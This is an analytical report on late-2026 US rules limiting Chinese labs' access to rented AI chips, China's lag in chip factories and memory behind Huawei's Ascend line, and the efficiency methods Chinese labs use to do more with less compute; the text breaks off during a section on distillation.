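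It's unclear how the threshold applies when a data centre has several Chinese customers. Suppose that five companies each rent 200 H100s in the same building. Each company's chips have a total TPP of about 3.2 million, well below the limit, but together the five companies' chips have about 16 million. Katten describes the threshold as applying to the compute that one company receives. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) argues that the text leaves open whether to count each customer separately or add them together. Small developers have the most to lose if the bureau adds them together, because other customers' rentals could push them over the limit.

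A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will reach unauthorised users. It applies even to shipments far below the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies.

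There are some exceptions:

- **Recommendation systems:** Online shops and social networks can keep using rented chips to choose what to show people. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that this excludes generative AI and that companies must make a submission to the bureau to qualify.
- **US companies:** American companies don't need the new licence to send chips to their own sites in the five countries, but they must report to the bureau every month.
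- **Chips in transit:** Shipments that were already on their way on 19 November can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December 2026.
- **Data centres in the US:** AnJie Broad reads the rule as covering only computing services from outside the US.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or, the bureau says, "face future export restrictions". According to VOA, the bureau's guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027 and confirms that officials will judge each request individually. AnJie Broad warns its clients that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. A slow review could therefore interrupt a training run even if the bureau eventually granted the licence.

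The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The bureau has acted without that change, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. It has some legal basis because the licence requirement applies to the chips and what their owners do with them, which the bureau has long regulated, rather than to cloud services themselves.

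Before anyone could test these questions, Nvidia reacted by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters cited.

### The labs most at risk

On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late and that Moonshot feared much longer waits between its flagship models. The report, which The Business Times carried, cited unnamed people familiar with the companies' operations. Neither company commented.

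Moonshot looks the most vulnerable because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. One source said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. At the usual pace, Kimi K4 would arrive in January 2027, about half a year before the source's estimate of mid-2027.

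Moonshot may still be able to rent some computing power, because the bureau could grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe, where new chip shipments don't face the licence requirement that now applies in Malaysia and Indonesia. But a large European data centre would still need a licence to serve Moonshot. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at an Indonesian site.

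Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then. One source partly blamed better US defences against distillation, and thought the new limits on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai might rent some compute abroad itself, or it might expect other Chinese companies to compete for the compute available in China.

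Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on Nvidia chips overseas. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba is a cloud company and can fall back on its own data centres in China. Triolo said that other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. That should make those two less dependent on computing power rented from foreign companies.

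The effect on ByteDance is harder to judge. It rented a huge amount of computing power in early 2025, and the exception for recommendation systems should protect the chips used to recommend TikTok videos, but not those used to train its Doubao models. The same hardware can often do both jobs, so the exception will be hard to police.

### Pretraining, experiments and serving users

A shortage of compute does the most damage to pretraining a new flagship, which needs thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. A calculation shows how little a lab could do at the new threshold. With 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 12,000,000 comes to:

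12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

In practice, chips might spend 40% of their rated capacity on useful calculations, which leaves 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training GPT-4, at Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then take:

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 67 million seconds, or just over two years

Switching to 8-bit numbers could halve this, but current flagship models need far more compute than GPT-4 did. A lab can't pretrain a competitive large model on a rental of this size. Renting the same amount from several providers wouldn't help much, because sites linked closely enough to train a single model would together fall under the rule.

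Experiments are easier to run on rented chips. Before a big run, researchers train small models to compare designs and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments needs about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The same 750 chips could finish it in a little over three days. A lab with several such rentals could run many experiments at once. It would still test fewer ideas than a richer competitor, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, which only a larger test will reveal.

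Post-training falls somewhere between the two. Much of the work can be spread out, because separate groups of chips can generate the model's attempts at problems, but updating a model with trillions of parameters still requires a powerful cluster.

Serving users is the easiest task to divide, since each customer's question can be answered separately. A company could answer some on H20s in China and others on small rentals in several countries. But a lab without enough chips for all its customers has to limit usage, raise prices or take chips away from research, and the choice becomes harder as people give models jobs that last for hours. The rule also covers this work, because the bureau set out to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

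### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

The best evidence that controls slow China comes from the choices Chinese companies make. Moonshot preferred foreign data centres even though it could have rented at home. If there were enough Chinese chips and they were nearly as good as foreign ones, losing the foreign ones wouldn't double the time between Moonshot's flagship models. Triolo likewise said China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training.

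The opposing argument is that each restriction gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. Moonshot now plans to ask them about training on their processors, according to one of Reuters' sources. Adapting a large training program to unfamiliar chips takes months of engineering, and few companies will do it while they can rent Nvidia's. Once they have switched, they have less reason to go back. Kyle Chan told VOA that developers who have already switched will have a head start. He expects the gap with the leading US models to widen in the near term, while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

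Within a year, the Trump administration has adopted policies that fit two opposing views. Opening H200 sales is consistent with keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while the November rule is consistent with denying them as much of it as possible.

The controls help Chinese chipmakers most if their main problem is a lack of customers. If they already sell every advanced chip they can make, more orders will raise prices and profits without adding many chips for years. Triolo's remark about capacity suggests that production is the tighter limit at present, so the controls probably slow China more than they help it over the next year or two. The longer-term effect is much less certain, because the extra money and engineering experience could eventually raise production.

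The steady lag since 2023 doesn't settle the dispute, because Chinese labs had H800s, H20s, smuggled chips and legal rentals for much of the four years of controls. Critics can still say that the controls have failed to hold China back, but nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them, or if they had worked as intended. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems can complete long training runs reliably and at close to the performance of leading Western developers' systems.

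## Can China make its own advanced AI chips?

Chinese companies already make AI chips. Huawei, the telecoms and phone company that designs most of them, expects about $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But the chips are several years behind Nvidia's, and there are far too few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The most pressing shortage is of memory rather than processors.

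### What an AI chip needs

An AI chip begins as a design, which a factory prints in layers on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. The factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging company mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the dies with data fast enough to keep them working. In the data centre, cables link thousands of chips, and software divides the work among them.

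No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory.

| Need | World leader | Main Chinese suppliers | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei | Three to four years behind in chip performance, partly because of the factories and memory |
| Factory | TSMC | SMIC | About half the transistor density |
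| Lithography machines | ASML | State-backed projects | No machine of the most advanced type in production |
| HBM | SK Hynix | CXMT | Three to five years behind |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Fairly strong, but unproven on large stacked AI chips |
| Links between chips | Nvidia | Huawei | Closest to parity |
| Software | Nvidia | Huawei | Years behind |

The gaps in factories, lithography and memory are the hardest to close, because all three depend on machines that the US and its allies restrict.

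### Small features from old machines

A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto the wafer to mark out the circuits. The narrowest lines it can print in one exposure are roughly:

line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ aperture

The width of the lines a chipmaking machine can print equals k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the aperture of its lens. The aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and k, which depends on the factory's technique, is about 0.28 at best. SMIC's best machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 40 nm wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, so they can print lines about 11 nm wide even with an aperture of only 0.33. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept them out of China.

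"7 nm" is the name of a generation of chips, not a measurement. The finest lines on such a chip are about 15 to 20 nm wide, which is too narrow for a single deep-ultraviolet exposure. A factory can split the dense pattern into sparser ones and print them one after another, placing each new set of lines in the gaps between the old ones. It can also coat both sides of every printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in place of one. TSMC used methods like these for its first 7 nm chips in 2018, before it moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

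Every extra step takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each step can also spoil some chips. If 30 extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, only 74% (0.99³⁰) would survive.

AI chips suffer more from defects than phone chips because they are much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

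This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026. The previous model, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in that model. The 950 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. On the assumptions in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide about 50 good dies instead of 14.

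### SMIC's slow progress

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, an analysis of a Huawei phone chip, found that N+3 is significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC began mass production at 5 nm in 2020.

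By this measure, SMIC has not been catching up. It started making 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable process. Huawei returned to the high-end phone market in 2023 with SMIC's 7 nm chips, five years after TSMC reached that generation. SMIC's N+3 process still falls short of what TSMC could do in 2020. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage in density through 2030.

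Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips have. A lab can try a published training method within months, but a chip factory needs machines it may be unable to buy and years of practice running them.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030. A machine that works in a laboratory must still be made reliable enough to run day and night in a factory.

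Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast 45,000 a month at SMIC alone by the end of 2025.

Even the lower figure looks like enough for Huawei's AI chips. At 50 good dies per wafer, 1.5 million chips with two dies each would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for the same factories, and KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that government officials have helped decide how much capacity each company gets. But unless yields are far worse than in this example, something other than factory capacity is limiting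 Huawei's AI chip output.

### The shortage of memory

HBM consists of stacked memory dies with thousands of tiny connections running through them. In HBM3E, the generation that South Korean companies began making commercially in 2024, a stack has eight or 12 dies and delivers up to 1.2 terabytes of data per second.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was about to start limited production of HBM3E in October 2026. Sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* said that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Because HBM3E is made by stacking layers of memory, small differences in the success rate per layer lead to large differences in yield. If all eight layers have to work, a 96% success rate per layer gives a yield of 72%, while 84% gives only 25%.

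One of the sources added that CXMT's product performed more like the older HBM3. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* puts the company three to five years behind the market leaders, which have moved on to HBM4. However, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* argues that the generation matters less than whether CXMT can make usable HBM at all, since HBM3E is good enough for powerful AI chips. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are testing CXMT's memory and could use it in products in 2027.

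Until now, Huawei has relied heavily on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory similar to that in phones and laptops
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
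- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but if they are roughly right, a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign memory and only a sixth use Chinese HBM. Huawei and several Chinese competitors have raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have made it harder to increase production.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

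Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a fair comparison has to use numbers of the same length. The speeds below are for 4-bit numbers, in quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Availability | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1.56 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
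| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 288 GB | Up to 22 TB/s |

The 950PR figures come from CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026). They are for the card Huawei launched, which is weaker than the chip it had announced. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Chip Huawei Ascend 960 về đích sớm ba quý* (2026) gives Huawei's specifications for the 960DT.

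Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT and has twice the memory and up to 5.5 times the bandwidth. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Like the H20, the 950DT compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is writing answers. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, it finds that the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar.

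The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved the launch of its 960DT AI chip from late 2027 to the first quarter. Huawei also promises to roughly double computing power with each annual generation. That would be faster than Nvidia's past pace. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years.

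If both companies kept to those rates, Huawei would gain on Nvidia by about 0.3 doublings a year. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT, a difference of 3.1 doublings, so Huawei would need about ten years to catch up. It may take longer, because the transistor density of SMIC's chips is barely improving. Huawei must therefore get most of its gains from larger dies and from putting more of them in each package, and both make defects more costly.

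The earlier launch also adds little total computing power while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but needs twice as much HBM, so a given supply of HBM supports the same computing power with either chip.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the first phone chips to use it have 53.5% higher transistor density. Chinese companies have long experience in packaging, and US rules don't cover most of the bonding machines involved.

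But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and large AI chips are much harder to stack. Using the same 70% yield for phone chips, Epoch AI calculates that half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia reportedly plans its own stacked chips for 2028, on a much denser process.

### A year's output

Analysts compare total chip output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will provide 23 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide about 1/26 of the computing power.

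Including other Chinese chip designers doesn't narrow the gap much. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone would still produce about 21 times as much, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. The gap is wider than in the earlier estimates of five or ten to one because those estimates included all the computing power already in each country, including Nvidia chips in China.

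The outlook depends mostly on memory. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei will probably make more than that, because the estimate leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM. In a much more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

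### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, each of which can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, mostly with optical connections between the racks. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that more than 1,000 systems based on its 910C chip are in use.

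Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. With Ascend 950DT chips, its theoretical 4-bit speed would match that of 468 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, or about seven of Nvidia's racks.

The chips can't all exchange data at full speed. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group, and eight groups form the whole system. Data travelling between groups shares links that can become congested, so the software must assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to chips that are close together. Huawei hasn't published enough measurements to show how well this works.

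The extra chips also use more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the CloudMatrix 384 used almost four times as much electricity as Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time and provided about 1.7 times the computing power. That comes to 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

The newer chips may be even less energy-efficient compared with Nvidia's. CNews reports that the 950PR card uses about 600 watts, or 385 watts for every quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, or 104 watts for the same speed. At 600 watts each, 8,192 of the 950PR cards would draw almost five megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. A company that can't get enough Nvidia chips may still accept the higher power use.

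### Training on Huawei chips

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers can use. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. The US export controls are likely to push more developers to use CANN, which would help Huawei find and fix its faults.

DeepSeek's experience shows that it is much easier to run a model on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train one. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips. But it optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Huawei's systems could run V4 on the day it came out.

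The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. They would equal about 80,000 H100s when computing with 8-bit numbers, more than 100 times the amount of rented computing power that triggers the new US licence requirement. They would also make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek wants them for running its models, and still relies largely on Nvidia chips for training.

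Some reports go further and claim that Z.ai trained its GLM models entirely on Huawei hardware. Z.ai did say this about GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026. Its technical report on GLM-5, the much larger language model that followed in February, describes adapting the model to run on Huawei and other Chinese chips, which doesn't show that Z.ai trained it on them. The claim is unproven for Z.ai's flagship models, because the company hasn't clearly said that it trained GLM-5 or its successors this way, and Triolo has said that developers mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

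Meituan's example shows that Chinese chips can train some models, but it is much harder to keep a flagship model's training going for weeks or months. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a system with 10,000 chips would lose one about every four and a half hours, and a system with 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. Developers regularly save their progress so they can restart after a failure, but every restart wastes time. Huawei's customers need many more chips than Nvidia's customers do for the same computing power, so more parts can fail.

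This is why Triolo will be watching long training runs in 2027. He also told VOA that the size of new Chinese models will depend partly on how much computing power developers can still get from the Nvidia chips they have. Chan says "the real benchmark" will be how well Chinese models perform when developers train them fully on domestic chips. Running well on Ascend isn't enough for DeepSeek's V4 to meet that standard, and a new flagship pretrained on Nvidia chips and finished on Huawei's wouldn't meet it either.

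## How do Chinese labs do so much with less computing power?

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. This is partly because Chinese labs build models that need fewer calculations for each word. They also follow other labs, which takes less computing power than going first. US companies and agencies say that Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, though this is disputed. All this has helped Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier, but it is much less useful for moving ahead of it.

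### Using a small part of the model at a time

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a conventional model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers divide most of each layer into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. The next token may go to different experts.

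DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. A larger model can store more knowledge, but the computing power needed to train it depends mainly on the number of active parameters, the ones used for each token. Chinese labs have since built larger models that use an even smaller share. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active, with a router that picks 16 of 896 subnetworks, called experts, for each token.

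With so many experts, the router picks some more often than others, which overloads the chips holding them while other chips sit idle. DeepSeek-V3's training program corrected this by adjusting the router's scores in fixed steps. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot instead calculates each correction from the spread of scores, so the corrections respond faster when the load changes.

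Mixture-of-experts designs reduce calculation but not memory use, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. That would nearly fill five of Nvidia's B300s or ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, leaving little room for users' text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post that announced the model, recommends running it on 64 or more linked chips. These models therefore need a lot of memory, which is what Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get.

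### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per token for each active parameter (two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it), that took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

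2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about eight weeks. heise online's *DeepSeek* quotes the company's warning that the cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the development of the R1-series models whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against judging the cost of a frontier model by its final training run.

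It's fairer to compare one final training run with another. The software developer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek v3* compares DeepSeek's model with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier and trained for 30.84 million chip-hours. Llama isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so all its parameters are active. The table applies the same formula to Llama and three Chinese models, using the token counts their developers reported. The figures for Moonshot's earlier model come from *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for Z.ai's model come from *GLM-5* (2026).

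| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

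Llama took about 11 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse. At $2 per chip-hour, training Llama would have cost $62 million. Llama also took about 11 times as many chip-hours, so each chip did roughly the same amount of useful work per hour for both models. DeepSeek's saving therefore came almost entirely from using fewer parameters per token, rather than from getting more work out of each chip.

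But Llama was unusually expensive to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek's final run cost about a fifth as much.

In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin says Chinese companies build comparable models for a tenth of the cost and sell them for a tenth of the price. Kimi K3 doesn't fit the claim about price. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot didn't price the model as a discount substitute. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, Kimi K3 scored four points below Claude Fable 5 at 38% of the cost,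 which is a good deal for many customers but far more than a tenth.

Kimi K3 probably also took a lot of computing power to train. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Z.ai used for GLM-5, pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as Kimi K2 and nearly as much as GPT-4.

### Cheaper attention and shorter numbers

Mixture-of-experts designs do little to reduce the computation needed for long documents. Models process text using attention, which in its standard form compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also keeps data about each earlier token in memory.

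Chinese labs use several remedies:

- **Compressed attention:** DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compact summary of each token. The version that Z.ai tested for GLM-5 keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for a common alternative.
- **Sparse attention:** DeepSeek later added a small indexer that quickly scores the earlier tokens, so that the model makes the full comparison only with the most relevant. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives the number as 2,048 for GLM-5.2, which can read a million tokens.
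- **Linear attention:** Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention doesn't look back at individual tokens. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as the model reads. In an experimental model from 2025, this cut memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

Z.ai's researchers estimate that sparse attention cuts attention calculations on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The saving is limited partly because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. In GLM-5.2, four layers share one indexer's choices, which Z.ai says cuts the operations per token by a factor of 2.9 at a length of a million tokens.

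Some shortcuts make a model less accurate. When Z.ai limited half the layers of a small model to nearby tokens, its score on a long-document test fell from 75 to 45, even after further training. Two linear attention methods also reduced accuracy. Moonshot nevertheless uses linear attention in most of Kimi K3, with full attention in about every fourth layer to recover details. The companies may have chosen differently because Z.ai was converting a finished model, while Moonshot designed Kimi K3 around linear attention.

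Low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in fewer bits, saves memory and time, but rounding errors can spoil training. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training and kept longer ones where errors would do the most harm. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit parameters from the first stage of post-training, so the model could adapt to the rounding before release.

US export controls may have encouraged this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently after the controls of October 2022. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, because ChatGPT appeared a month later and any company with millions of users wants to spend less on each answer.

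### Why following costs less

The first developer of a method has to pay for the ideas that fail as well as the one that works. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens of further training to introduce sparse attention. Z.ai then adopted the method for GLM-5 without paying to invent it, and needed only about 20 billion tokens, or 2% as many, to match the performance of its previous attention mechanism.

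A follower can gain a lot just from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1-preview in September 2024, but the release showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

Methods also improve across the whole industry, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling. Using models from 2012 to 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group, has since argued that the compute needed to match a capability someone else has already reached might fall 60-fold in a year.

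The range matters a great deal to a follower. If compute needs halve every h months, a lab with 1/r of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after:

wait = h × log₂(r)

The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and shows how much compute the follower would need to match the leader's model after six months.

| Pace of improvement | Fall in compute needed per year | Share of leader's compute needed after six months | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
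|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 74% | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 59% | 27 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 44% | 17 months |
| High estimate | 60-fold | 13% | 7 months |

Chinese labs have trailed the leading US labs by around six months or slightly more. If methods improve at the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate, a Chinese lab relying on better methods alone would need more than half the leader's training compute to stay that close. So either Chinese labs use more compute on their best models than the national totals suggest, or methods for catching up improve much faster than the central estimate, or the labs are getting help from elsewhere. High estimates of how fast methods improve may partly reflect such help, because comparisons of later models' scores include gains from distillation, better data and practice on similar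 tests.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold from November 2022 to October 2024. That's about 19-fold a year, but the drop reflects cheaper chips and price competition as well as better methods.

Chinese progress is less surprising given these trends. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI's central estimate implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sixfold in that time, which is almost exactly the difference in compute between the two models. DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, since V3 was stronger than the original GPT-4. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's design and training make it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Nobody outside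 the company has confirmed the figure, and even if it's right, it is close to the industry's usual pace.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Post-training needs examples of good work. Hiring human experts to write them is slow and expensive, especially when one example is a programming task that takes all day. A stronger model can produce worked solutions in minutes. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts or suggest new problems.

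Such examples are especially useful before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one success. If studying a stronger model's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only ten, which saves a lot of compute for a lab with few chips.

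Developers routinely distil their own models. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of Kimi K3, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into the model it released. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

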